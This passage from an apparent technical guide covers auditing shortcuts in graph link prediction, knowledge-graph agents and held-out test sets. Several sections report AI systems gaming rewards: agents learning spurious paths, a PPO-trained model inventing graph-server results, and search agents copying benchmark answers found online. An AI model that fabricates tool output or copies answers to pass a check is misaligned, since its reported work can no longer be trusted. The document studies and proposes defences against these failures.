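The proposed repair divides the original graph into clusters with many internal edges and few edges between them, then uses one cluster for training and others for testing. Few routes run between clusters, so separating them leaves most distances unchanged. On inductive versions of WN18RR, a graph of word meanings, this lowered PageRank's average from 66.0% to 45.1%, close to the 46.2% it scores on the original graph.

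That average covers two very different test graphs. PageRank scored 24.0% on one and 66.2% on the other, where the best trained model scored 75.5%. The repair removes the distortion caused by cutting up the graph, but nearby entities can still be good guesses if they were good guesses in the original graph. Most trained models also scored lower on the new WN18RR data, by 27% to 61%. This drop is consistent with reliance on the shortcut, but the new graphs may also be harder for other reasons. On the new versions of FB15k-237, three of the five trained models scored higher.

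### Giving rare entities more weight

Instead of changing the data, evaluators can change how much each question counts. Moon and Ko (2026), in *How Sharp and Bias-Robust is a Model?*, propose a framework called PROBE, which gives each test question the weight

$$w = \frac{1}{(\epsilon + \delta)^{\beta}}$$

Here $\delta$ is the number of training triples that contain the correct answer, $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero, and $\beta$ sets how strongly to favour rare answers. With $\beta = 0$, every question counts equally, as in ordinary evaluations. With $\beta = 0.8$, a question whose answer appears in 100 training triples counts about one-fortieth as much as one whose answer appears once.

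The weights changed which of four models came first on WN18RR. The scores are weighted averages of the reciprocal rank:

| Model | $\beta = 0$ | $\beta = 0.4$ | $\beta = 0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| RNNLogic | 0.482 | 0.426 | 0.368 |
| pLogicNet | 0.474 | 0.409 | 0.354 |
| TuckER | 0.469 | 0.420 | 0.367 |
| RotatE | 0.464 | 0.423 | 0.375 |

RotatE moved from last to first, but its lead at $\beta = 0.8$ is only 0.007. The scores are averages of three runs without margins of error, so the new order is tentative.

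Weighting also makes the results noisier. Suppose 900 of 1,000 test questions have answers that each appear in 100 training triples, and the other 100 have answers that each appear in one. At $\beta = 0.8$, the standard formula for effective sample size, $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$, shows that the weighted average is about as reliable as an unweighted average over 150 questions. A team should calculate the effective sample size before interpreting small differences. It should also choose $\beta$ before seeing the results, so that it can't pick the value that favours its own model.

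The second version of PROBE, by Moon and colleagues, also accounts for how often the correct entity appears with the relation in question. In their example, Barack Obama appears in many triples but hardly ever with the relation for sports team membership, so a question combining the two is rare even though the entity is popular. The new weight is the product of two factors, one for the entity's popularity and one for the relation's share of that entity's triples.

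PROBE reduces the reward for using popularity by an amount that someone has to choose, but a model can still rely on popularity. Matched negatives are better for testing whether a model has learned anything else, while PROBE's weights suit a team that already knows it cares more about rare entities.

Breaking accuracy down by degree is simpler, but it also needs a baseline. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *A Topological Perspective on Demystifying GNN-Based Link Prediction Performance*, proved that even an untrained predictor has higher precision on nodes with more edges. If one node has 20 hidden edges and another has one, random guesses will be right 20 times as often for the first. They also found that graph neural networks do not always do better on well-connected nodes. On a collaboration network, accuracy fell as degree rose, and on a citation network it rose and then fell. Poor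 results on low-degree nodes are therefore not inevitable, and they are not enough to show that a model relies on a shortcut.

### When correcting for degree is wrong

Well-connected nodes are more likely to have a missing edge, provided that edges go missing at random. In the invented graph of 1,000 nodes, the chance of an edge is about 20 × 20/3,800, or 11%, between two high-degree nodes and 0.1% between two low-degree nodes. A system that searches all unconnected pairs for missing edges should take this hundredfold difference into account.

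Michael Zietz and colleagues formalised this information as a degree-based edge prior. They shuffle a network's edges many times while keeping every node's degree fixed. A pair's prior probability of having an edge is the share of shuffled networks in which it is connected. They recommend the prior as a baseline for biomedical networks, where they found that information other than degree often accounted for only a small part of a predictor's performance. The prior can be used both as legitimate evidence about a pair and to show how little a model has added to it.

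Matched negatives remove this evidence from training. As explained for contrastive retrievers, the ideal score is the logarithm of how likely an example is among the positives divided by how likely it is among the negatives. Random negatives are equally likely to be any unconnected pair, so degree affects the score. Matched negatives appear in proportion to $k_i k_j$, which cancels the effect. The two ideal scores differ by exactly that term:

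$$s_{\text{random}}(i,j) = s_{\text{matched}}(i,j) + \ln k_i + \ln k_j + \text{constant}$$

A team can therefore train the model on matched negatives, so that it has to learn patterns other than degree, and then add the degree terms back before searching the whole graph. The studies described here did not test this combination.

In the dark-web results, logistic regression beat the degree product by 0.672 to 0.550 on matched pairs. But when Novák and colleagues had both methods rank every possible target for each source, the degree product's average reciprocal rank was 0.165, about twice logistic regression's 0.081. Logistic regression had trained on matched negatives, which gave it little signal that popular sites receive more links. The autoencoders did better than both, at 0.201 and 0.214, but mainly on sources with many links. When each source counted equally, they scored 0.145 and 0.152,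 against 0.147 for the degree product.

By contrast, the corrected benchmark was the better guide to recommendation quality on Aiyappa and colleagues' 90 graphs. The two findings are compatible because a benchmark with matched negatives can identify the methods that have learned most about a graph's structure, while the best way to score actual recommendations may still need to include degree. The dark-web result also comes from a single, unusual graph.

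Correcting for degree is therefore a mistake when estimating how many of a system's suggestions will be right in use, or when users will treat its scores as probabilities. It is also a mistake when degree helps cause new edges. For example, an airport with many routes attracts more airlines because passengers can change planes there, so a predictor of new routes should take the airport's degree into account.

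Correcting for degree is appropriate when a node's degree mostly reflects how much people have studied it. A protein may have many known partners because laboratories have studied it for decades, and a model that predicts more partners for it has learned about research habits. To check for this, an auditor can look for data that cover every pair in a defined set, such as a systematic laboratory screen. If degrees counted from the published literature predict the screen's results poorly, they mainly reflect how much each protein has been studied.

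Recommenders also call for caution because their suggestions shape their next training set, as with clicks. Suggesting popular accounts can therefore make degree look even more predictive. A randomised trial that hides some of these suggestions can show how many of the new links would have formed anyway.

For most systems, an auditor should report both the AUC with matched negatives and the ranking over all candidates, with the degree product's score beside each. If Novák and colleagues had reported only the AUC, logistic regression would have looked better than counting links, and a team that deployed it would have given users worse suggestions.

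## Checking the paths of agents that walk a knowledge graph

A link predictor returns only a score, but an agent that walks a knowledge graph also returns the path it took, which looks like an explanation. An auditor can check that every edge in the path is in the graph, but a path that passes this check can still give no reason to believe the answer. Agents learn such spurious paths because the usual reward depends only on where the walk ends.

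### Traversal as a decision process

*Multi-Hop Knowledge Graph Reasoning with Reward Shaping* (Lin, Socher and Xiong, 2018) treats the walk as a series of decisions. The state is the agent's current node and the question, which consists of a starting entity and a relation. The actions are the node's outgoing edges, plus a loop that lets the agent stay there once it has found an answer. After two or three steps, the agent receives a reward of 1 if it is at a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Training makes the choices on rewarded walks more likely.

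In one example, an agent must find where Barack Obama was born but has no birthplace edge to follow. It can follow an "endorsed by" edge to John McCain, then go to the United States, where McCain lives, and then to Hawaii, which is part of the United States. None of these facts bears on where Obama was born, but the agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching Hawaii if the training data list it as the answer.

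A supporting path to Hawaii would earn the same, so the reward gives the agent no reason to prefer it. Which path wins depends on the agent's existing habits. Suppose the agent assigns a score to each whole path and turns the scores into probabilities with the usual softmax function. If path $i$ has probability $\pi_i$ and reward $r_i$, and the average reward is $J$, the expected change in the path's score is proportional to

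$$\pi_i\,(r_i - J)$$

If the agent takes a supporting path 2% of the time, a spurious one 10% of the time, and otherwise fails, $J$ is 0.12. The supporting path's score changes by 0.018 and the spurious path's by 0.088, so the spurious path's score rises five times as fast. Lin and colleagues point out that spurious paths usually outnumber supporting ones, so agents often find them first.

### Reward shaping and action dropout

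A reward of 1 or 0 also causes trouble when the graph is incomplete, because an agent that reaches a right answer missing from the graph earns nothing. Lin and colleagues therefore shaped the reward with a link predictor that they had trained beforehand:

$$R = R_b + (1 - R_b)\,f(e_s, r_q, e_T)$$

Here $R_b$ is the original reward and $f$ is the predictor's estimate that the starting entity $e_s$ has relation $r_q$ to the final node $e_T$. An agent that stops at an unlisted answer receives a reward of 0.8 if the estimate is 0.8. This doesn't discourage spurious paths, because $f$, like $R_b$, depends only on the final node.

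Action dropout randomly blocks some of the agent's outgoing edges during training. If each edge is blocked half the time, a habitual three-edge path is fully open on only one walk in eight, and the agent has to try other paths on the rest. The agent still gets no more reward for a supporting path than for a spurious one, but it is more likely to find both.

The table shows the mean reciprocal rank of the correct answer, multiplied by 100, on the development sets of five graphs:

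| Graph | Full method | Without shaping | Without action dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| UMLS (medical terms) | 73.0 | 67.7 | 61.3 |
| Kinship | 75.0 | 66.5 | 65.4 |
| FB15k-237 | 38.2 | 35.1 | 31.0 |
| WN18RR | 43.8 | 45.7 | 39.1 |
| NELL-995 | 78.8 | 78.4 | 76.1 |

Action dropout helped on every graph and had a larger effect than reward shaping. On WN18RR, reward shaping made results worse, perhaps because the link predictor was less accurate there than the path-based agents and added noise. These scores measure the agents' answers, so they are only indirect evidence that the agents took better paths.

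### Demeter's siblings

*Reward on Path* (Gao, Lei and colleagues, 2026) studies systems in which one language model proposes a sequence of relations, a program follows it through the graph, and a second language model picks the answer from the entities reached. One test question asks who Demeter's siblings were. A version trained without the paper's path reward proposed going to Demeter's parents and then to the parents' children, which led to Hera, Poseidon, Hestia, Hades and Zeus. It also proposed the sibling relation but stopped one step short, at two intermediate nodes that have only ID codes, and the second model returned those codes as its answer. The full system followed the sibling relation for both steps and reached Zeus, the only answer the benchmark lists for the question.

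Going from Demeter up to a parent and down to that parent's children differs from following the sibling relation, because it also finds half-siblings and can lead back to Demeter. But in Greek mythology all five gods are Demeter's siblings, so the path classed as spurious gave a more complete answer than the benchmark's. An auditor who counts every departure from the reference path as an error would be too strict here.

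A clearer case is a training question about which language people speak in the region where the newspaper *Khorshid* circulates. The newspaper's own language is the right answer, but looking it up skips the region and would give the wrong answer for a newspaper published in a minority language.

To tell such paths apart without labels for them, Gao and colleagues trained a small reward model that scores a path given the question. For each known answer, they put all the paths that reach it into a group and trained the model to score the group highly as a whole. A weak path can then keep a low score as long as a better one in the group has a high score. They also penalised each path in proportion to its impurity:

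$$\xi = 1 - \frac{\text{number of correct answers the path reaches}}{\text{number of entities the path reaches}}$$

A path that reaches the right answer by luck on one question will usually reach wrong entities on others, so the model can learn to give it a low score. But the penalty is accurate only if the benchmark lists every correct answer. The route through Demeter's parents reaches five gods, and its impurity is 0.8 because the benchmark lists only Zeus. If all five were listed, its impurity would be 0.

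Gao and colleagues tested the reward model on development questions with several paths to the answer, and counted how often it ranked the annotated reference path first. The questions came from WebQSP, where most answers are one or two steps away, and CWQ, where answers can be farther.

| Method of ranking paths | WebQSP | CWQ |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the question's wording | 58.6% | 26.7% |
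| Overlap with the known answers | 75.9% | 21.3% |
| GPT-4o | 83.3% | 59.7% |
| Learned path reward | 88.3% | 70.3% |

Even complete agreement with the known answers is therefore a poor guide to the reference path on longer questions.

They then used the learned reward to train the model that proposes paths, first on paths from the graph and then by reinforcement learning on its own proposals. In the second stage the reward was gated, so a path that reached no correct answer earned nothing. The results are F1 scores, which combine the precision and recall of the final list of answers:

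| First stage | Reinforcement learning | WebQSP | CWQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paths weighted by learned reward | None | 80.8 | 61.5 |
| Paths weighted by learned reward | Learned reward | 81.9 | 62.8 |
| Paths weighted by learned reward | 1 for reaching an answer | 80.6 | 61.0 |
| All answer-reaching paths weighted equally | 1 for reaching an answer | 77.8 | 59.5 |

Reinforcement learning with the simple reward did not improve on the first stage. The learned reward added about one point, a modest gain given that repeated runs of the full system on WebQSP had a standard deviation of 0.6. Choosing better paths for the first stage added 2.8 points on WebQSP.

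### Shortest paths as training labels

Benchmarks seldom record which facts support an answer, so many systems learn from the shortest paths between the question's entities and the answer. *Ground-Truth Subgraphs for Better Training and Evaluation of Knowledge Graph Augmented LLMs* (Cattaneo, Luschi and Justus, 2025) measures how good these paths are as training labels. It uses 32,099 questions that a language model wrote from parts of Wikidata, a public knowledge graph, and records the exact facts needed to answer each one.

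One question asks for the canonisation status of Gregory the Illuminator's grandchild. The supporting path goes from Gregory to a child, then to a grandchild, and then to "saint". Gregory is also a saint, so the shortest path is a single edge from him to "saint", which bypasses the grandchild. A system trained on the shortest path learns to look up Gregory's own status instead of his grandchild's.

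The problem grows with distance from the answer, because there are more ways to reach it. On questions that need four steps, only 13% of the facts on the shortest paths were supporting facts, and the shortest paths missed more than 72% of the supporting facts. But some shortcuts are harmless. To find the country of the administrative region that contains the village of Nieuw-Weerdinge, an agent can follow the village's own "country" edge and skip the region.

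Cattaneo and colleagues trained three retrievers on each kind of label, with three runs for each:

| Retriever | Correct answers, shortest paths | Correct answers, supporting facts | Supporting facts found, shortest paths | Supporting facts found, supporting facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SR | 45.3% | 51.8% | 23.7% | 30.2% |
| RoG | 64.2% | 67.5% | 46.4% | 54.7% |
| SubgraphRAG | 75.1% | 78.2% | 75.4% | 79.1% |

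Each column heading ends with the training labels used. All three retrievers did better when trained on supporting facts than on shortest paths, mostly on multi-step questions. The test questions came from the same process as the training labels, which may have helped the retrievers trained on supporting facts. The gains are still good evidence that retrievers learn poor search behavior from shortest paths, because the questions were the same in both conditions.

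### Rewards for naming the right entities

When the supporting path is known, designers can reward the agent for following it. Kansal and Jha (2026), in *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models*, did this for multiple-choice medical questions that a language model had written from paths in a medical knowledge graph. The model they trained does not walk the graph. It writes out its reasoning, and the reward measures how much of the path's vocabulary appears there:

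$$R_{\text{path}} = \min(1.2\,c + 0.3\,m,\; 1.5)$$

Here $c$ is the share of the words in the path's entity names that appear in the reasoning, and $m$ is 1 if there are at least two matches and 0 otherwise. Kansal and Jha added the second term to discourage trivial matches. They also multiply the reward by a repetition penalty, so that the model can't raise its reward by repeating itself, and cap the total.

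These safeguards are weaker than they look. The second term is an optional bonus, so a single match still earns some reward. The cap has no effect because the two terms can't exceed 1.5 anyway. The reward also doesn't depend on relations, so a model that names a drug and a disease scores the same whether it writes that the drug treats the disease or causes it.

The reward for the final answer is 0.1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong. A wrong answer whose reasoning mentions every entity therefore receives 0.5 in total, more than the 0.1 for a right answer whose reasoning mentions none. Gao and colleagues' gated reward avoids this problem by giving nothing to a path that misses the answer.

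In tests on an 8-billion-parameter model, supervised training alone gave 70.9% accuracy. Adding reinforcement learning raised this to 79.3% with the path reward alone, 79.5% with the answer reward alone and 82.2% with both, so the path reward added only 2.7 points to the answer reward. Combining the path reward with two others, for resembling an expert's reasoning and for a well-organised style, lowered accuracy to 55.2%.

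Another result suggests that these differences are unreliable. When the reward was 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, adding the path reward gave only 68.0%, 14 points below the best version. GRPO uses only the differences in reward within a group, and right and wrong answers differed by 1.0 in this version and 1.1 in the best one. Kansal and Jha used groups of two, in which the answer with the higher reward gets the same advantage however small the difference. The two versions should have trained the model almost identically, so the 14 points probably reflect unstable training more than the design of the reward.

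### Fabricated graph results

An agent can also invent its evidence. *Efficient and Transferable Agentic Knowledge Graph RAG via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes KG-R1, a 3-billion-parameter language model that queries a graph server for up to five turns before it answers. The server returns the relations of an entity or the entities at the other end of a relation, and these results go into the transcript that the model reads on the next turn. The reward has terms for format, valid queries, a correct final answer and retrieving an entity that belongs to the answer.

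The team also trained a version with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which uses a second model, the critic, to estimate how much reward to expect. This version learned to write the server's results itself. When asked who directed *Inception*, it wrote a query and then a made-up result in the server's format, listing Christopher Nolan, Barack Obama, Elon Musk, Albert Einstein and Michael Jordan. Its answer credited Nolan as director and the other four as co-directors.

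The team's explanation is that the critic could not distinguish invented results from real ones. This may be part of the cause, but the critic only estimates the reward. If the code that computes the reward also reads results from the transcript, listing many famous names is an easy way to include a correct one.

Without turn-by-turn rewards for format and valid queries, the system answered 69.3% of WebQSP questions correctly with GRPO, which needs no critic, and 59.6% with PPO. On CWQ, the scores were 52.0% and 35.7%. Adding those rewards raised GRPO's scores to 82.8% and 65.3%, but the PPO run didn't have them, so the fairer estimate of GRPO's advantage is 10 points on WebQSP and 16 on CWQ.

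Changing the algorithm does not close the loophole, because GRPO will also reinforce an attempt that earns a higher reward than the rest of its group by inventing a result. A safer design takes the evidence from the server's log and ends the model's turn as soon as it writes a query. An auditor can then compare every result in a sample of transcripts with the log.

Even the GRPO version did not always rely on the graph. It retrieved an entity from the correct answer on only 77.5% of WebQSP questions and 52.1% of CWQ questions, less often than it answered correctly. Unless the two measures match names differently, it got at least 5% of WebQSP and 13% of CWQ questions right without retrieving the answer, perhaps by answering from memory.

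### Repeated evidence and early stopping

An agent may find several paths to the same conclusion that all start from a single study, which makes the support look stronger than it is. In *GraphEcho*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents notice this. They built graphs of evidence for and against 800 fictional claims and varied the number of paths separately from the number of studies. With one path from one supporting study, Qwen3-4B gave the claim a probability of 87.5%. Five paths from that study raised it to 95.0%, and five paths from five studies raised it to 95.4%, so repetition had nearly as much effect as new evidence. Qwen3-8B did better. Its probability went from 85.0% with one path to 83.2% with five paths from the same study and 89.1% with five paths from five studies.

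When agents explored the graphs themselves, extra paths from the same study led all four models tested to spend 6 to 39 percentage points more of their steps on evidence they had already read.

To correct this, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with a composite reward:

$$R = R_{\text{verdict}} + 0.4\,R_{\text{count}} + 0.4\,R_{\text{coverage}} - 0.4\,R_{\text{echo}} - 0.05\,R_{\text{cost}}$$

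The verdict term is 1 for a correct judgment and −1 for a wrong one. The count term rewards the agent for correctly reporting how many separate sources it has read. The coverage term rewards it for the share of available sources it reached. The last two terms penalise repeat visits and the number of steps.

Training raised accuracy on the fictional claims by 41.5 percentage points and cut the rate of repeat visits by 36.9 points. But the agent now took only about two steps. In graphs with six sources, it read about a third of them, while the untrained model had read more than four-fifths. On real scientific claims, the trained agent also made repeat visits less often, but its accuracy fell.

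The reward formula may explain why. Three of the five kinds of training graph have only two sources, so an agent that reads both and stops earns nearly the maximum. The other two kinds have six. An agent that reads two of the six, counts them correctly and reaches the right verdict earns 1.52, compared with 1.75 for reading all six. Stopping after two sources therefore loses little reward in training, provided that those two point to the right verdict, which is less predictable with real evidence.

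A simpler fix is to merge paths from the same source before the agent starts. On the fictional claims, the trained agent was only about four points more accurate than the untrained model with merged paths, and the trained agent reached fewer sources and made more repeat visits. Merging requires reliable records of where each piece of evidence came from.

### Attraction to hubs

Graph hubs make all of this worse, because so many routes run through them. On a connected undirected graph, a random walker's long-run share of visits to a node is the node's degree divided by the total number of edge ends:

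$$p_i = \frac{k_i}{2m}$$

where $k_i$ is the degree of node $i$ and $m$ is the number of edges. With these shares, each node sends $\frac{k_i}{2m} \times \frac{1}{k_i} = \frac{1}{2m}$ of the visits along each of its edges. The same amount flows in both directions along every edge, so the shares don't change. A node with 50 of a graph's 200 edge ends receives 25% of visits, whatever the question.

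Personalised PageRank weakens the effect by sending the walker back to the question's nodes, but does not remove it. Take a wheel-shaped graph in which 50 nodes form a ring and each is also joined to a central hub. The hub has 50 edges and each ring node has three, which makes 200 edge ends. From any ring node, the walker moves to the hub a third of the time. If it restarts from one ring node and the damping factor is $d$, the hub's share $h$ satisfies

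$$h = \frac{d}{3}(1-h), \qquad \text{so} \qquad h = \frac{d}{3+d}$$

The hub gets 25% of the walk's visits without restarts ($d = 1$), 22% with $d = 0.85$, and still 14% with $d = 0.5$. At $d = 0.5$, each of the starting node's neighbours on the ring gets 9.3%, although they and the hub are all one step from the start. A node two steps along the ring, where the answer to a two-step question might be, gets 1.8%.

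Designers can penalise hubs by dividing each node's score by its degree. In the wheel with $d = 0.5$, this ranks the nodes two steps along the ring above the hub. But it also moves the hub from second place to sixth, which is a serious error when the hub is the answer, as the Netherlands is in the question about Nieuw-Weerdinge. Dividing by the square root of the degree penalises hubs less and leaves the hub in fourth place, above the nodes two steps away. An auditor should report results separately for questions with high-degree and low-degree answers, because a penalty can improve the average while making results much worse for one group.

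Reweighting edges for each question, as Lau and colleagues do, is more selective. A "country" edge can keep a high weight when the question asks for a country and lose it when the question asks for a person's teacher. However, a language model has to do extra work for every query.

Trimming a graph to fit into memory can also favour hubs. Lin and colleagues limited each node to between 256 and 512 neighbours and kept those with the highest PageRank. An agent at a large hub could therefore move on to other popular nodes but not to obscure ones. An auditor should check for such trimming before attributing the bias to the agent.

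### Deletion and rewiring tests

The path an agent reports may not have produced its answer. An auditor can check by changing the graph and rerunning the agent with the same settings.

The first test deletes the edges that the agent cites. It must also delete reversed and duplicate copies, since an agent can replace "doctoral advisor" with "doctoral student". If the answer stays the same, the auditor should check whether the graph still contains another supporting path. If no such path remains, the agent probably relied on memory, popularity or a spurious route.

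Deleting any edge can disturb an agent by changing its list of options, so the test needs a control that deletes the same number of unrelated edges from nodes of similar degree. If deleting cited edges changes 120 of 200 answers (60%) and the control changes 16 (8%), the cited edges account for a difference of 52 percentage points.

The second test keeps the cited path and deletes nodes the agent visited but did not cite. If this changes many more answers than the control does, the citations leave out something the agent used. A large effect doesn't always mean the agent reasoned badly, because it may have needed to visit a node to rule that node out.

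The third test rewires the graph without changing how many edges of each type a node has. The auditor takes two facts with the same relation and swaps their tails, for example by giving Marie Curie another physicist's doctoral advisor and giving that physicist Curie's advisor, Gabriel Lippmann. When asked where Curie's advisor studied, an agent that follows the graph should name the new advisor's university. If it still names the École Normale, where Lippmann studied, it has not used the advisor edge. The share of questions on which an agent keeps giving the old answer estimates how much of its accuracy doesn't depend on the facts in the graph. For agents built on language models, the auditor can repeat the test with invented names to distinguish answers recalled from memory from those that favor popular entities.

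Finally, the auditor should score paths and answers separately. Assessors read each question and path, without being told whether the answer was right, and decide whether the path supports it. An invented sample of 200 questions might come out like this:

| | Path supports the answer | Path does not |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 110 | 40 |
| Wrong answer | 15 | 35 |

The agent is right 75% of the time, but 27% of its right answers lack support. If further training raises the number of right answers to 160 but lowers the number with support to 100, the agent has become better at reaching answers but worse at justifying them. A wrong answer can have a supporting path if the graph contains an error.

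Real systems show similar gaps. In Cattaneo and colleagues' tests, the version of RoG trained on supporting facts retrieved 72% of the correct answers but only 55% of the supporting facts. Across the systems they compared, the share of supporting facts retrieved predicted final accuracy much better than the share of answers retrieved.

A good path does not guarantee a right answer either. Gao and colleagues' system gave an incomplete or wrong answer to 490 WebQSP questions. In 58% of these cases, it had proposed the reference path and the model that picked the answer made the mistake, so retraining the path generator would not fix those errors.

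## Building a held-out audit

Most of the tests described so far check for a cue that someone already suspects. A held-out audit measures how well the whole system does on questions and labels not used for training, tuning or model selection, so it can expose cues that nobody has thought of.

Many teams hold out a random tenth of their data for this audit. That shows whether a ranker has memorised its training queries, but not whether it relies on shortcuts, because the held-out tenth contains the same shortcuts as the rest. For example, MIRACL's queries came from the openings of articles, so a retriever that simply prefers opening paragraphs will do as well on a random tenth of MIRACL as on the other nine tenths.

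### What to change between training and audit

A split removes a cue only if it changes whatever makes the cue work.

| What is new in the audit | Cues this removes | Cues this leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Time period | Memorised answers, topics that were in the news during training | Length, layout, labelling habits, a preference for the newest page |
| Sources | Site names, page templates, URL patterns | Writing conventions that all the sources share, labelling habits |
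| Entities | Memorised facts about particular people or products | A general preference for well-known names |
| Annotators | Personal habits | Effects of the shared instructions, and of how documents were chosen for labelling |

Changing all four at once is the hardest test, but if the score falls, nobody can tell which change caused it. The new questions may also just be harder. Running a ranker that learned nothing from the labels, such as BM25, on both sets helps to check this. Suppose a trained ranker's nDCG@10 falls from 0.62 on the random split to 0.50 on the audit, while BM25's falls from 0.45 to 0.43. The audit questions are then only slightly harder, and most of the trained ranker's drop probably comes from cues that no longer work.

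For cues that the auditor does suspect, running a partial-input baseline on the audit data shows whether the split has removed them.

### Splitting a graph

The usual random split of a graph's edges leaves the degree cue and any leaked inverse relations in place. It also lets a model predict earlier edges from later ones. In a citation graph, for example, a 2025 review that cites two papers from 2020 is a strong hint that one of them cites the other, but that hint wasn't available in 2020.

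A time-based split trains on edges up to some date and tests on later ones, so the model can't use later edges to predict earlier ones. It can still score well by favoring popular nodes, because well-connected nodes often go on attracting edges. The dates can also be misleading, since many knowledge graphs record when an editor entered a fact, which may be long after it became true. If one editor recorded Marie as Pierre Curie's spouse in 2020 and another added the reverse triple in 2026, a split at 2025 tests the model on the second triple after training it on the first, which already contains the answer.

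An unseen-node split holds out nodes and all their edges, so the model can't recognise these nodes or rely on their past annotations the way the drug-binding models did. But most methods need a few visible edges around each new node, and a model can count those edges or measure distances along them. It can also use cues in the nodes' text or other features.

The held-out split should match how the system will be used. A random split suits a system that fills gaps in an existing catalogue, provided the gaps are random. A time-based split suits a recommender whose users and products mostly exist already, while a model that will screen new molecules should be tested on nodes absent from its training data.

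### How reuse wears out a test set

Even a well-designed audit set becomes less informative each time a team uses it to choose between systems. Suppose 100 rankers would each answer 70% of all possible queries correctly, and a team tests them on the same 1,000 queries. The standard error of each score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{1000}} \approx 0.0145$$

or 1.45 points. If the rankers' errors are independent, the best of 100 scores is on average 2.5 standard errors too high. The winner therefore scores about 73.6%, although it is no better than the others. The table shows this inflation in points:

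| Systems compared | 1,000 queries | 4,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 4.7 | 2.3 |

Real systems tend to make the same mistakes, which reduces the inflation from luck. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 image classifiers. In an average pair, one was right and the other wrong on 15% of images, compared with 38% if their errors had been independent. The inflation is proportional to the square root of this rate, so a similar overlap among the 100 rankers would reduce it from 3.6 points to about 2.3.

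Experiments also suggest that ordinary reuse of a test set does limited damage. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 models on image and language tasks and compared choosing among 30 settings by validation score with choosing by test score. Tuning on the test set inflated scores on every benchmark but hardly changed the order of the models. In 20 of the 24 main combinations of model and benchmark, the average gain was smaller than the normal variation between runs. On CIFAR-10, a standard image dataset, tuning on the test set gained nothing in 48% of runs, nearly always because both methods had picked the same settings.

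When researchers rebuilt the test sets of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, accuracy fell by 3–15% and 11–14% respectively, but mostly because the new images differed from the old ones. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) describes a study of about a hundred machine-learning competitions on Kaggle that found little sign of substantial overfitting to the test data.

None of these results is about search, and they don't rule out much greater damage when a team uses each result to design its next system. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) simulates an analyst with 10,000 training examples, 10,000 held-out examples and 10,000 features of pure noise. The analyst kept features that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then built a classifier from the best 500. The classifier scored over 63% on the held-out set, though no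 classifier could be expected to beat 50% on new data.

A participant who knows nothing about the task can inflate their score on a held-out set using only the scores from earlier submissions. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes such an attack on a leaderboard with yes-or-no labels. The attacker submits random answers many times, keeps the submissions that score above 50%, and takes a majority vote among them on each item. With 4,000 hidden labels and 400 random submissions, a rough calculation puts the final score at about 57%.

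### The reusable holdout and the Ladder

Dwork and colleagues' remedy, the reusable holdout, limits how much each answer reveals about the audit data. A program holds that data and compares a system's training score with its audit score. If the two differ by less than a slightly randomized threshold, the program returns the training score, so the team learns only that the scores are close. Otherwise, it returns the audit score with random noise added and subtracts one from a fixed budget. When the budget reaches zero, the program stops answering.

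In the simulation, a version with a threshold of 4 points prevented the overfitting, but the reported accuracy could still be off by up to 4 points, which is too coarse for choosing between two good rankers. The theorem that provides the formal guarantee requires about 55 million audit examples for 100 answers accurate to within 5 points, with 95% confidence and a budget of ten. Dwork and colleagues used much looser settings in their simulation and did not intend the theorem's values for direct use.

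Another problem with using this method for a held-out audit is that the audit data differ from the training data on purpose, so the two scores will often be far apart and nearly every answer will use up some of the budget. The theorem allows any other estimate in place of the training score, so an auditor could build two sets in the same new way, give one to the developers, and use the score on that set for the comparison.

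Blum and Hardt's Ladder method publishes a new score only if it beats the team's previous best by a clear margin. Otherwise it repeats the previous best. One version sets the margin at one standard error of the difference between the two systems. Suppose the best ranker so far got 70.0% on 1,000 queries and each new one differs from it on 100 of them. The margin is then about 1 point, so the leaderboard would still show 70.0% if a new ranker got 70.6%, but would show 72.0% if it got 72.0%.

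The Ladder blocks most of the majority-vote attack because few random submissions beat the previous best. Its worst-case error grows only with a power of the logarithm of the number of submissions, while under ordinary score reporting the error grows with the square root of that number. Blum and Hardt also replayed 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle contest using the Ladder and got almost the same leaderboard as Kaggle. That contest had little overfitting, so the replay shows that the Ladder does little harm. The evidence that it helps comes from the simulated attack.

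The Ladder suits contests better than audits because it reports the old best score when a ranker gets worse, which hides a decline that an auditor may be looking for. Keeping one score per team also relies on each team having only one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the amount of data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds.

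Both methods assume that the audit set is a random sample of the queries that matter. They stop a team from fitting chance patterns in that sample. But if short documents are relevant more often in both the training and the audit data, a ranker that relies on length will still pass the audit.

It is often simpler to choose all the candidates before looking. *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (2019) gives formulas for both approaches. To estimate the accuracy of $T$ systems to within $\varepsilon$, with probability $1-\delta$ that all the estimates hold, a team that fixes the systems in advance needs

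$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2T/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

queries. A team that redesigns its system after every result, and uses a fresh set each time, needs $T$ times as many in total. For ten systems, 5 points and 95% confidence, that is about 1,200 queries or 12,000.

### Agents that find the benchmark

An agent with web access can defeat an audit without any tuning by finding the test questions online. Researchers at Scale AI named this problem search-time contamination (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, *Search-Time Data Contamination*, 2025). They tested three agents from the search company Perplexity and checked whether any page the agents retrieved was a copy of the benchmark on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets.

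The agents retrieved a copy for about 3.4% of the 2,500 expert questions in Humanity's Last Exam, about 1% of the short factual questions in SimpleQA, and 2–4% of the graduate-level science questions in GPQA. In one log, the agent found the recorded answer and used it in place of its own calculation.

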